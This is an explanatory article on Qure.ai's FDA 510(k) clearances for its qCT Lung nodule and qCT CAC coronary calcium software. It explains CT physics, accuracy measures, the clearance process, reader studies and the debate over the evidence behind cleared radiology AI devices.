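# Qure.ai's FDA clearances for lung nodule and coronary calcium software

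## What Qure.ai announced and the background to it

Qure.ai is a Mumbai company that makes software for analyzing X-rays and CT scans. On 30 November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared two of its programs for chest CT. qCT Lung finds, describes and measures pulmonary nodules, small rounded spots in the lung that are usually harmless but sometimes an early cancer. qCT CAC measures coronary artery calcium, hardened deposits in the heart's arteries that indicate a higher risk of heart disease. Both programs received 510(k) clearance, which lets a company market a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

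Qure.ai issued its release, *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026), from New York and Chicago. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held its annual congress in Chicago from 29 November to 3 December, and both programs were on show there, according to Hall's *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software for Lung Nodule and Coronary Artery* (2026). Imaging Technology News' *Qure.ai to Introduce Care Coordination Platform, New AI Reporting Capability* (2026) covers two other Qure.ai products at the congress, which are separate from the clearances: a new version of qTrack, its patient follow-up software, and a tool that drafts X-ray reports for a physician to edit and sign. The drafting tool is investigational and has no FDA clearance.

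Some accounts date from December. Yesil (2026), for instance, wrote *FDA Clears AI Chest Scan Screening Tools* on 2 December, two days after the event.

*Qure.ai Adds Two FDA 510(k) Clearances (qCT Lung and qCT CAC)* (Pennic, 2026) describes the programs most fully. qCT Lung looks for nodules between 4 and 30 millimetres across. (Hall's article misprints this as "4 to 30 cm".) It reports each nodule's diameter, volume and texture, whether it contains calcium, and whether it is spiculated, meaning that fine spikes radiate from its edge. qCT CAC works on dedicated heart scans and on routine chest scans ordered for other reasons. It gives an overall calcium score, a risk group (one of four), and a breakdown by artery.

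Pennic gives Qure.ai's totals as more than 40 FDA-cleared findings, over 20 US health systems and over 250 US sites. Qure.ai's homepage, *AI-Native Care Pathways*, gives the first figure as 40, and Imaging Technology News refers to "250+ US hospitals" rather than sites. A "finding" is the company's unit of count, not the FDA's. Qure.ai calls its platform "the Industry's Most Comprehensive AI for Chest Care" in the headline of its release. Neither Pennic nor Hall compares the platform with any competitor's range, so the superlative is best read as advertising.

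### When the FDA decided

The FDA's decisions and Qure.ai's announcement have different dates, and the decision dates are harder to establish. The FDA gives each 510(k) submission a number beginning with K and publishes a database entry for each device it clears. The entry for qER-CTA, an earlier Qure.ai program, is typical. It includes the number (K251610), the date of receipt (27 May 2025), the date of decision (8 September 2025), the device's legal category, and a link to a summary. The summary is the most useful part for an outsider because companies use it to describe how they tested the device.

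Neither Pennic nor Hall gives a K number or a decision date for qCT Lung or qCT CAC. *Qure.Ai Technologies*, a copy of the company's FDA records, lists nine devices, the newest from 16 January 2026, but neither of the two new programs. The FDA therefore probably made both decisions between mid-January and the end of November.

The company's running count may help date qCT Lung's clearance. In February 2026 Imaging Technology News (2026) put the total at 26 cleared indications across nine products. By 23 September Qure.ai was celebrating 36 findings. Pennic reports that qCT Lung brought 10 findings in a single decision, which would account for the increase. If "indications" and "findings" are the same unit, and the FDA cleared nothing else in between, then it cleared qCT Lung at least two months before the company announced it. Both assumptions are uncertain, and the matching totals could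 be a coincidence.

Such a lag would not be unusual for Qure.ai, though. The FDA (2026) cleared qXR-Detect, the ninth device on the list, in a letter dated 16 January, and Imaging Technology News reported the nine-product total on 26 February, almost six weeks later. A company with a large radiology congress coming up has an obvious reason to wait to announce a clearance.

### The company

Qure.ai was founded in 2016. Its chief executive, Prashant Warier, is also a co-founder, according to the company's *Co-Founder & CEO of Qure.ai recognised as a 2025 Bloomberg New Economy* (2025). Reuters' *Indian healthcare AI startup Qure.AI aiming for IPO in two years* (2025) names the Indian firm Fractal Analytics as the main backer and lists Peak XV Partners and Novo Holdings, the controlling shareholder of the drug maker Novo Nordisk, among the other investors. By May 2025 the company had raised $125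 million. Its homepage now shows a longer list of backers that includes Lightspeed, MassMutual Ventures, HealthQuad and the drug company MSD, but not Fractal or Peak XV. Their absence could reflect a change of ownership or just a choice of which logos to display.

Warier told Reuters in the same interview that he hoped to turn a profit in the next financial year and then go public. In a fuller version of the story, Sadam quotes him as saying that a share offering was at least two to two and a half years away, which means mid-to-late 2027 at the earliest. Warier would not discuss the firm's value, but Sadam gives an earlier figure of $264 million. In September 2026 the Nasdaq exchange congratulated Qure.ai on the Nasdaq tower in Times Square, but this was publicity and does not indicate a listing.

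The products fall into families by type of scan, and the names follow the families: qXR for chest X-rays, qER for CT scans of the head, qCT for CT scans of the chest. These are the nine devices listed in *Qure.Ai Technologies*, with the dates of the FDA's decisions:

| Type of scan | Device and date of FDA decision |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | qXR-BT (21 December 2021), qXR-PTX-PE (22 August 2023), qXR-CTR (22 September 2023), qXR-LN (22 December 2023), qXR-Detect (16 January 2026) |
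| Head CT | qER (17 June 2020), qER-Quant (30 July 2021), qER-CTA (8 September 2025) |
| Chest CT | qCT LN Quant (16 August 2024) |

Many of these do one narrow job. qXR-BT checks the position of a breathing tube, and qXR-PTX-PE flags X-rays that may show a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung, as MedTech Spectrum's *Qure.ai receives 510(k) FDA clearance for chest X-ray solution* describes. The head CT programs cover emergencies such as bleeding in the skull and fractures. Before this announcement, qCT LN Quant was the company's only US chest CT program. The FDA's clearance letter, *qCT LN Quant*, classifies it as software that manages and processes images. The clearance for qCT Lung goes further and covers detection and diagnosis. qCT CAC extends the company's chest CT software to the heart.

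Software of this kind learns from large collections of past scans, so those collections are valuable to developers. Imaging Technology News reports that Qure.ai has acquired Dedomena's medical imaging data, along with "associated strategic assets". Qure.ai says its models are built on more than 1.5 billion images and records.

### What a chest CT scan records

Warier's pitch for the two programs is that "a single chest CT informs both lung and heart care". What the scanner measures helps explain why this is possible, and why it is harder for the heart than for the lungs.

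In a CT (computed tomography) scanner, an X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the opposite side measure how much of the beam gets through. A computer combines several hundred of these views to calculate how strongly each small block of tissue in one cross-section of the body absorbs X-rays, and shows the result as a grey image called a slice. The table moves the patient through the ring, so the scan produces a stack of slices running from above the lungs to below them. A 30 cm stretch makes 300 slices if each is 1 mm thick, and 60 if each is 5 mm thick.

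Each point in a slice has a number on the Hounsfield scale, which takes its name from Godfrey Hounsfield, the engineer who developed the first CT scanner for patients. If μ is the strength with which the tissue absorbs X-rays, then

$$HU = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{water}}{\mu_{water} - \mu_{air}}$$

The Hounsfield scale is defined so that water is 0 and air is −1000. Healthy lung, which is mostly air, measures about −850, fat about −100, and muscle and blood roughly 40 to 60. Calcium deposits usually start at about 130 and can exceed 1000.

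Slice thickness matters because each number in a CT image is an average over the thickness of the slice. A 4 mm nodule, the smallest in qCT Lung's range, can be simplified to a block of tissue at 40 units surrounded by lung at −850. In 1 mm slices, it appears at 40 units in four images. In a 5 mm slice that contains all of it, 4 mm of tissue is averaged with 1 mm of lung, and the value drops to −138. If the nodule straddles two 5 mm slices, with 2 mm in each, it appears in both at −494, as a faint smudge that a tired reader could miss.

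A nodule is usually defined as being at most 30 mm across. Anything larger is a mass, which doctors treat as probable cancer until they have shown otherwise. Most nodules are harmless, such as scars from old infections or small lymph nodes. They stand out on CT because they are denser than the air-filled lung around them, by almost 900 units in the example above.

Coronary calcium builds up over years as part of the fatty deposits, or plaque, that narrow the arteries feeding the heart muscle. A young, healthy artery has none. The more calcium there is, the more plaque there tends to be, and the higher the risk of a heart attack. But calcium is only a marker. Some plaque contains none, and a doctor cannot tell from the amount of calcium how narrow the artery has become. Calcium in a coronary artery is never reassuring, but several patterns of calcium in a lung nodule are, because they point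 to an old, healed infection.

A CT scan of the lungs also includes the heart, so it captures any calcium in the coronary arteries. Radiologists can overlook that calcium partly because of how they view the images. A screen cannot usefully show two thousand shades of grey, so a radiologist chooses a range of the Hounsfield scale to display from black to white. In a range suited to the lungs, the heart and its calcium both look nearly white. Software avoids this problem because it processes the Hounsfield values directly.

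Coronary calcium is hard to measure on a routine chest scan because the heart moves. A coronary artery is only a few millimetres wide and can move further than its own width in a single beat. For a dedicated calcium scan, technicians attach an electrocardiogram so that the scanner can collect data when the heart is most nearly still in each beat, a technique called gating. Routine chest scans are not gated, so a small bright deposit may blur into a larger, dimmer one or disappear. AuntMinnie's *Zebra Medical wins FDA nod for CAC analysis software* notes that calcium has usually been measured on gated scans, which expose patients to extra radiation. It also reports the clearance of a program for ungated scans from another company, Zebra Medical Vision, so Qure.ai is not the first to try to measure calcium on routine scans.

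Contrast also complicates calcium measurement. For many chest scans, staff inject an iodine-based liquid into a vein, which can raise the brightness of blood from about 40 Hounsfield units to several hundred. This makes clots and tumour edges easier to see, but it makes calcium harder to measure because the blood inside the artery becomes about as bright as the deposits in its wall. A few developers have tackled this problem. In April 2026, *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Software for Evaluating Coronary Artery and Aortic Valve* (Hall, 2026) reported a clearance for Bunkerhill software that measures calcium on contrast-enhanced scans, reportedly the only product of its type. Contrast interferes much less with assessing nodules, because they are surrounded by air.

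### How to measure accuracy

Developers of medical software report accuracy using several measures whose names are easy to confuse. The example below, with invented numbers, covers all of them. Suppose a company runs a nodule detector on 1,000 scans, and a panel of expert radiologists has already decided which scans contain a nodule. The panel's decisions are called the reference standard.

| Invented example | Nodule present | No nodule | Total |
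|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks the scan | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Software does not mark it | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of scans with a nodule that the software marks, which is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of scans without a nodule that it does not mark, which is 720 out of 900, or 80%. Both depend on the panel's judgment of which scans have nodules. If the experts missed a real nodule and the software marked it, the table counts that mark as an error.

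Sensitivity can be counted by scan or by nodule, and the two figures can differ a good deal. If a scan has three nodules and the software marks one, the result counts as a success by scan but as one out of three by nodule. It is hard to interpret an accuracy claim without knowing which count it uses.

False positives per scan is the total number of wrong marks divided by the number of scans, and one scan can have several wrong marks. If the software in the example put 240 wrong marks on the 900 scans without nodules and 60 on the 100 scans with them, that makes 300 over 1,000 scans, or 0.3 per scan. A company could also leave out the scans that contain nodules, which would give 240 over 900, or about 0.27. Radiologists have to look at and dismiss each wrong mark, so this number measures how much of a nuisance the marks are to them.

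Positive predictive value is the chance that a marked scan contains a real nodule, which is what a patient would want to know. Here it is 90 out of 270, or 33%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends on how common nodules are among the patients scanned. If only 10 of 1,000 scans had a nodule, the same software, at 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, would mark 9 of those 10 and 198 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 207 marked scans, about 4%, would then contain a nodule. A positive predictive value from a test set rich in nodules therefore doesn't apply to a hospital where nodules are scarcer.

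The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with a nodule gets a higher score from the software than a randomly chosen scan without one. The software marks any scan that scores above a threshold the company picks. Suppose the company picks a stricter threshold, so that the software marks 70 of the 100 scans with nodules and 45 of the 900 without. Sensitivity drops to 70% and specificity rises to 95%. Each threshold gives a pair like this, and plotting sensitivity against the share of nodule-free scans wrongly marked produces the curve. Drawing straight lines between the points for the two thresholds here, and for marking nothing and marking everything, gives an area of about 0.90. A perfect program has an area of 1, and a coin toss has an area of 0.5.

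The area under the curve doesn't show where the company set the threshold, and a hospital has to use that setting. Both thresholds in the example lie on the same curve, which has an area of 0.90. At the looser threshold, two out of three marked scans contain no nodule, and the software misses 10 of the 100 scans with nodules. At the stricter one, 45 of the 115 marked scans (39%) contain no nodule, but the software misses 30 of the 100 scans with nodules.

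## What an FDA 510(k) clearance establishes

To decide on a 510(k) clearance, the FDA compares a new device with one already legally on sale, called its predicate. The name comes from section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires companies to notify the FDA before marketing a device. How much a clearance shows about a program like qCT Lung depends on the predicate and the tests the company ran.

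The FDA puts devices in three classes by risk, and radiology detection software is in class II, the middle one. Clearance is easy to confuse with the other kinds of FDA status in this table.

| Status | What the company has to show | Typical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and listing | Nothing about performance: the company tells the FDA who it is and what it sells | Nearly all devices on sale |
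| 510(k) clearance | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | Class II |
| De Novo classification | Safety and effectiveness on the device's own evidence, because there is no predicate | New types of low or moderate risk |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Safety and effectiveness on the device's own evidence, under the strictest review | Class III |

510(k) clearance is by far the most common route to the US market for AI medical devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues (*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025) counted 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by July 2023. Of these, 668 had a 510(k) clearance, 20 a De Novo classification and 3 a premarket approval.

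The FDA distinguishes approval from clearance in its letters. When it approves a device, it writes that "the PMA is approved". When it cleared qXR-LN, Qure.ai's program for marking suspected nodules on chest X-rays, the FDA (2023) wrote only that the device was "substantially equivalent" and that the company could therefore market it. The letter also refers Qure.ai to a regulation on misbranding, 21 CFR 807.97, which forbids companies from presenting a clearance as official approval. The rule doesn't apply to commentators, and many of them write "approved" anyway, as in the titles *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) and *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (IntuitionLabs, 2026).

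### The steps of a 510(k) review

The company starts by choosing a predicate. For qXR-LN, Qure.ai chose Auto Lung Nodule Detection, a Samsung program that also marks nodules on chest X-rays. For qXR-Detect, which marks a wider range of abnormalities, it chose Chest-CAD from Imagen Technologies. The predicate has to be legally marketed, but it doesn't have to be the best product available. PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains that a device authorized through De Novo can also serve as a predicate, so the first device of a new type opens the cheaper 510(k) route to its competitors.

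The FDA then asks whether the new device has the same intended use as the predicate. If it does, the FDA compares their technology. The technology can differ if it raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness and the company's data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A device that fails either test needs a De Novo classification or a premarket approval. For example, Qure.ai could not have used the Samsung program as the predicate for software that declares X-rays normal without a physician looking at them. That would be a different intended use, and it would raise a new question about the safety of results that no physician checks.

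"Same intended use" leaves more room than it might seem to. Intended use is the general purpose of a device, here to point out possible nodules to a physician. The indications for use are narrower and specify the patients, images and users, and these can differ from the predicate's. The FDA published Qure.ai's comparison of the two programs, and qXR-LN has the wider indications in several respects:

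- The Samsung program marks nodules of 10 to 30 mm, and qXR-LN marks nodules of 6 to 30 mm.
- The Samsung program reads only X-rays taken from back to front, the usual view for a patient who can stand. qXR-LN also reads front-to-back views, which are common for patients in bed.
- The Samsung program runs on Samsung's own X-ray systems and is not for patients with other kinds of lung lesion. The indications for qXR-LN contain neither restriction.

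Qure.ai argued that its tests covered the difference in size, and the FDA accepted the two devices as equivalent.

Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device. qXR-LN is a "medical image analyzer" under regulation 21 CFR 892.2070. The FDA proposed moving such programs from class III to class II in 2018, as AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II* reports, and later did so. Innolitics' *qXR-LN*, a copy of the FDA record, includes the full text of the regulation. Companies must set their test methods in advance and show that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". The test set must contain enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with conditions that can be mistaken for the target. The labelling must describe situations in which the software may fail.

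These controls require more than equivalence. A nodule detector that only matched a useless predicate would not satisfy them, because it would not help anyone read scans better. Critics of the 510(k) route often overlook this requirement, which makes the evidence for detection software better than the phrase "substantially equivalent" suggests.

qCT Lung probably comes under a neighbouring regulation, 892.2090, because it has clearance for both detection and diagnosis. PolicyRisk reports that the FDA placed this type of software in class II in an order effective 13 June 2025. The classification had already applied since May 2018, so the order wrote existing practice into the regulations and didn't relax the requirements.

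The FDA received the qXR-LN submission on 20 June 2023 and cleared it on 22 December. The FDA often puts reviews of detection software on hold. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that, by the agency's own account, it did so at some point with every submission it cleared under one product code over several years, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. The FDA letter for qXR-Detect gives a submission date of June 2025 and a receipt date of 8 December. That would fit a hold followed by new material from the company, although the letter doesn't mention a hold.

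If the review succeeds, the FDA sends a letter clearing the device only for the indications attached to it. qXR-LN is cleared for frontal chest X-rays of adults, as a second reader after the physician. A hospital that used it on children or let it read X-rays alone would go beyond what the FDA reviewed. In the letter, the FDA also warns that clearance does not mean it has found that the device complies with other legal requirements, such as those on manufacturing quality and adverse event reporting.

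The FDA also publishes the company's summary of the submission. The agency cautions on its list page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that these summaries leave out most of what a submission may contain, so the FDA may have seen numbers that a summary lacks.

### Qure.ai's tests of qXR-LN

Companies usually submit two kinds of study for detection software. In a standalone study, the software reads a set of images by itself and the company compares its marks with a reference standard. In a reader study, also called a multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) study, several clinicians read the same images with and without the software to measure how it affects their performance.

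For the standalone study of qXR-LN, Qure.ai collected chest X-rays from 40 sites in eight US states. About 31% came from portable machines, which often produce poorer images. Five board-certified radiologists set the reference standard, and they had each patient's CT scan and report to help them. The FDA summary from 2023 gives these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity by nodule | 84.1% |
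| False positives per image | 0.18 |
| Sensitivity by scan | 93.8% |
| Specificity by scan | 81.1% |
| Area under the curve, by scan | 0.945 |

qXR-LN found 84.1% of the nodules that the radiologists could see on the X-ray. A nodule that showed up on CT but not on the X-ray did not count as a miss. That is a fair way to test an X-ray reader, since no program can mark what the image doesn't contain, but it means that the software found a smaller share of all the nodules the patients had.

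Qure.ai compares its 84.1% with 80.7% for the Samsung program. The two figures come from different tests and cover different ranges of nodule size, so they don't show that qXR-LN is the better detector. A fair comparison would require running both programs on the same X-rays. It would also help to know how qXR-LN performs on nodules of 6 to 10 mm, because the predicate was not intended to detect them. Qure.ai analyzed its results by nodule characteristics, but the summary doesn't include the breakdown.

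The summary doesn't give the number of X-rays either, though the margins of error allow an estimate. The sensitivity by scan is 93.83%, with an interval from 88.94% to 97%, which fits 152 correct out of 162. The specificity of 81.09%, with an interval from 76.3% to 85%, fits 253 out of 312. The test set would then have had about 474 X-rays, a third of them with nodules. (Two other intervals seem to contain misprints. The one for sensitivity by nodule runs from 77.97 to 97.24, which is lopsided around 84.10, and 90.24 would make it symmetrical.)

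If those counts are right, 152 of the 211 X-rays that the software marked had a nodule, or 72%. The percentage would be much lower at an ordinary hospital. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 chest X-rays there have a visible nodule. At the same sensitivity and specificity, qXR-LN would mark about 19 of those 20 and 185 of the 980 without one, so about one in eleven marked X-rays would have a nodule.

In the reader study, radiologists, lung specialists and emergency physicians read each X-ray first unaided and then with the software's marks. Their main score was the area under an AFROC-type curve, which is roughly the chance that a reader rates a correctly located nodule higher than the most suspicious spot on an X-ray without nodules. A reader who calls an X-ray abnormal but points to the wrong place gets no credit.

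With the software, the average score rose from 0.733 to 0.810, a gain of 0.076 (95% interval 0.050 to 0.103). Sensitivity by nodule, the share of nodules the readers found, rose by 12 percentage points. False alarms fell very slightly, by 0.008 per image.

This is decent evidence that the software helps people find nodules on X-rays. However, each reader always worked unaided first and then looked again with the marks. A second look can turn up a nodule even without software, so part of the gain may not come from qXR-LN. The order does match the device's intended use as a second reader. The summary also omits the number of readers and any separate results for radiologists, so it is unclear whether radiologists gained as much as emergency physicians did.

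Qure.ai's later study of qXR-Detect avoids the problem of the second look. According to the FDA summary, 18 readers reviewed 301 X-rays twice, once with the software and once without it, in sessions at least 28 days apart. The order varied between blocks of X-rays. By the second session, the readers had probably forgotten the X-rays.

| | Without qXR-Detect | With qXR-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Localization score (weighted AFROC) | 0.689 | 0.751 |
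| False positives per image | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity | 89.0% | 93.4% |
| Specificity | 55.6% | 62.2% |

Seventeen of the 18 readers improved. Their specificity was low, since without help they wrongly flagged 44% of the normal X-rays. Physicians could hardly work like that in practice, but readers in a study know that they are being tested, that the set is probably rich in disease, and that no patient will have to come back for a needless scan. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either column alone, though even the difference may not carry over to a busy clinic.

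### Updates after clearance

A company that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new 510(k). This is awkward for software that improves with more data, so Congress added section 515C to the Act. It lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it wants to make and how it will test them. If the FDA clears the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without another 510(k).

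qXR-Detect has such a plan, and the FDA summary describes two permitted changes. Qure.ai may retrain the existing model on new chest X-rays from US sites. It may also replace the part of the model that extracts features from the image, currently a convolutional neural network, with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its picture from small neighbouring patches, whereas a transformer can relate distant parts of the image to each other directly.

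For either change, Qure.ai has to compare the new version with the old one on a fixed test set and meet criteria set in advance. It then locks the model, so the software doesn't keep learning in the hospital, and informs users through revised labelling and release notes. The plan allows no new outputs, new indications or workflow changes. If Qure.ai made a change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and did not submit a new 510(k), the device would be adulterated and misbranded under the Act.

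The arrangement seems sensible, but it makes a clearance weaker evidence about the product in use. After a change of architecture, hospitals would be running a substantially different model from the one the 18 readers used. The tests in the plan are standalone measures such as sensitivity, specificity and area under the curve, and there is no mention of a new reader study in the summary. A program can score better on its own and still help physicians less, for instance if its extra detections are ones they would have made anyway. A hospital that relies on the published reader results should ask which version it is getting.

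### Whether clearance is enough evidence

People often treat a clearance as proof that a device is safe and useful. Spelled out, the argument runs something like this:

1. The FDA cleared the device.
2. The FDA clears a device only if it is as safe and effective as its predicate.
3. The predicate is safe and effective.
4. The device works as well in hospitals as it did in the company's tests.
5. When physicians find more with the device's help, their patients do better.
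6. Therefore the device is safe and useful.

The statement about the FDA's standard is roughly true, but the agency relies on data from the company, and those data need not include a direct comparison with the predicate. The FDA describes its work on the listed devices as including "a focused review of the device's overall safety and effectiveness", so some critics go too far when they write as if it didn't consider safety at all.

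Most criticism focuses on the predicate. It may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and Lin and colleagues warn that small risks could build up over the generations. Suppose the FDA accepted every detector whose sensitivity was within two points of its predicate's. After five generations, a detector could be ten points worse than the original, even though each clearance had met the rule. For nodule detectors on X-rays, though, the requirement to show better reading limits this drift. The Samsung program had its own reader study, in which nodule sensitivity rose by 10.8 points. Drift is more of a concern for device types whose special controls don't require such a study.

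The clearance is weaker evidence of how the software will perform in hospitals than of how it performed in testing. qXR-LN was tested on X-rays from 40 sites, which is unusually many compared with the median of four that Lin and colleagues found among devices that reported a number. But the study used existing scans, and nobody's care depended on the result. A hospital may have older machines or different patients, and its physicians may not use the software as instructed.

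The clearance process doesn't test whether software like qXR-LN improves patient outcomes. A reader study cannot show whether finding more on a chest scan helps patients.

#### Studies of cleared devices

Several research groups have used the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices to examine the public evidence for cleared devices as a whole. IntuitionLabs counts 1,614 entries in the update of 4 September 2026, about 76% of them in radiology. MedTech Dive reports 331 authorizations in 2025, the most in any year. The list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices for it mainly by searching summaries for AI-related terms, and leaves out new devices until it has published their summaries. A program that isn't on the list may still have clearance.

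Lin and colleagues read the summaries for their 691 devices and found that 46.7% did not report a study design and only 24% gave a figure for sensitivity. Six devices had data from a randomized trial, and three had data on patient outcomes. By this standard, qXR-LN, which the FDA cleared after the period they studied, has one of the better summaries, even though the summary omits the numbers of X-rays and readers.

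In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices cleared up to December 2025. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. In radiology, they found registered trials for three of 1,059 devices. These numbers are probably too low, because the team found trials through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any that began after clearance or that the company left out of its summary. Still, the undercount would have to be enormous to change the finding that few cleared devices have been tested on patient outcomes.

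It is harder to say whether thin evidence leads to faulty devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some of them several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for a similar link in 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. They estimated that devices with missing study information were recalled at a 39% higher rate, but the interval runs from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. They call this an association, though the data are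 also consistent with no link.

Recalls are a crude measure of how well software reads scans. The FDA's list includes entire scanners with some AI inside, and Lin and colleagues found recalls for lubricating grease that could spoil head images and for noise that could damage hearing. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices they studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and they suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that the big scanner manufacturers are public companies, and complicated machines have more parts that can fail. A nodule detector that misses too many nodules may never prompt a recall, because a hospital rarely learns what the software overlooked.

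#### Why a reading aid might need less proof

Defenders of the present system reply that, unlike a drug, a mark on an X-ray affects a patient only if a physician acts on it. The physician still has the original image and can ignore the mark. They therefore think it is enough to show that the software helps physicians read more accurately, since physicians can rely on existing knowledge about how to treat the diseases they find.

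There is also a practical case for not requiring a trial that measures deaths from lung cancer. Suppose again that 2% of chest X-rays show a nodule, and that one nodule in 20 is cancer. Among 10,000 patients, about 200 would have a nodule. An extra 12 points of sensitivity, as in the qXR-LN results, would mean finding 24 more of these nodules, perhaps one of them cancer. The trial would therefore need hundreds of thousands of patients and many years. By the time it finished, the company would probably have replaced the software.

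This is a good reason not to demand a mortality trial before a company can sell a nodule detector, but evidence of benefit is still missing. Some studies would be cheaper than a mortality trial and more informative than a reader test. For example, a hospital could introduce the software in some departments before others and count the cancers, follow-up scans and biopsies in each. That would show whether the gain holds in practice and how many extra procedures patients undergo.

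The physician is also a better safeguard against false marks than against missed nodules, because the physician can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but nothing draws attention to a nodule the software missed. This matters less with qXR-LN, because the physician is supposed to have read the X-ray already, but a physician who expects the software to catch mistakes may read less carefully the first time. qXR-Detect shows its marks during the first reading, so the physician may focus on them from the start.

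### The petition to exempt radiology software

A petition to the FDA recently tested the idea that physicians will catch the software's errors. In October 2025, the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked the agency to exempt four types of radiology AI, covering triage, detection and diagnosis, from the 510(k) requirement under certain conditions. qXR-LN belongs to one of these types, and qCT Lung probably does too. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* explains that a company with at least one cleared device of this kind could have launched a similar one without a new submission. Some of the evaluation would have moved to after launch. Qure.ai already had a cleared detector, so it would probably have benefited.

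Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI innovation gap* argues that slow regulation also does harm. It cites a projected US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. If the software does help, every year of delay means missed disease. The argument is serious, but its strength depends on how much the software helps, which the missing studies would have to establish.

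Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The RSNA, a radiology society, objected that it would let entirely new products into clinics without FDA review, including ones with novel architectures and data sources. The American College of Radiology, whose comment AuntMinnie covers in *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*, asked for conditions if the FDA granted the petition, including a narrower set of eligible companies and devices and more transparency before and after launch.

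The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, the FDA responded to the claim that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less safe or effective by pointing out that, for an individual patient, nobody may know the correct diagnosis until after the software has contributed to a wrong one. On a screening mammogram, a physician often cannot tell a correct mark from a false one without a biopsy. The same can be true of a suspicious lung nodule.

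The agency also rejected the idea that one clearance qualifies a company to make other devices. Clearing one device against one predicate doesn't show that the company will choose the right data or reference standard for its next device. Detecting a suspicious spot and scoring how suspicious it is require different tests, so experience with one doesn't show competence in the other. By the same reasoning, Qure.ai's results with nodules on X-rays are weak evidence of how well qCT Lung describes nodules on CT.

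The FDA recommended change control plans like the one for qXR-Detect to companies that want to move faster. The agency is still revising its approach to AI. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and asked for comments on how to evaluate such products before sale and monitor them afterwards. The answers could affect Qure.ai's tool for drafting X-ray reports, which doesn't quite fit the rules for software that marks images.

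## Finding, describing and measuring lung nodules with qCT Lung

The FDA treats finding, describing and measuring nodules as different tasks, and each needs its own evidence because each can fail differently. If the software fails to mark a nodule, a cancer may go unnoticed for a year or more, while a measurement error can make a harmless scar appear to grow and may lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

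### The four jobs of radiology software

Triage software (CADt) moves scans with a suspected emergency up the reading queue without marking where the problem is. Qure.ai's qER-CTA does this for head scans, and *510(k) K251610*, a copy of its FDA record, classifies it as triage software. Triage helps most when a delay of minutes matters, as in a stroke, but a scan showing a lung nodule can nearly always be read in the normal order.

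Detection software (CADe) marks suspicious places on an image for a clinician to check. Diagnosis software (CADx) describes or assesses a suspicious place. In some CADx products, a person has to find the place first. For example, a radiologist using RevealAI-Lung, from the Seattle company RevealDx, clicks on a nodule, and the program scores how closely it resembles known cancers rather than known harmless nodules. The FDA (2026) cleared RevealAI-Lung in January. Measurement software calculates the size of a nodule and, if there is an earlier scan, how fast the nodule is growing.

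| Job | What the software does | FDA regulation (21 CFR) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Moves suspicious scans up the queue | 892.2080 | qER-CTA |
| Detection | Marks suspicious places | 892.2070 | qXR-Detect |
| Diagnosis | Describes or assesses a place that may be cancer | 892.2060 | RevealAI-Lung |
| Measurement | Calculates size and growth | 892.2050 | qCT LN Quant |

qCT Lung probably comes under 892.2090, the combined regulation for detection and diagnosis. It also measures nodules, but neither Pennic nor Hall mentions triage.

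The regulation number does not always show what a piece of software does. Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI detects nodules and marks them for a radiologist to check, but the FDA cleared it in May 2026 under 892.2050, the regulation for software that manages and processes images, according to Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI*. The special controls for that regulation are voluntary technical standards, mostly for image formats. They do not require a study with human readers, though Fujifilm submitted one. A hospital that wants to know how a company tested its detector therefore has to look at the FDA summary.

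### Texture, spiculation and calcification

A nodule's appearance gives radiologists clues about whether it is cancer. Size is usually the strongest clue, and bigger nodules are more worrying. qCT Lung also reports three features of a nodule's appearance.

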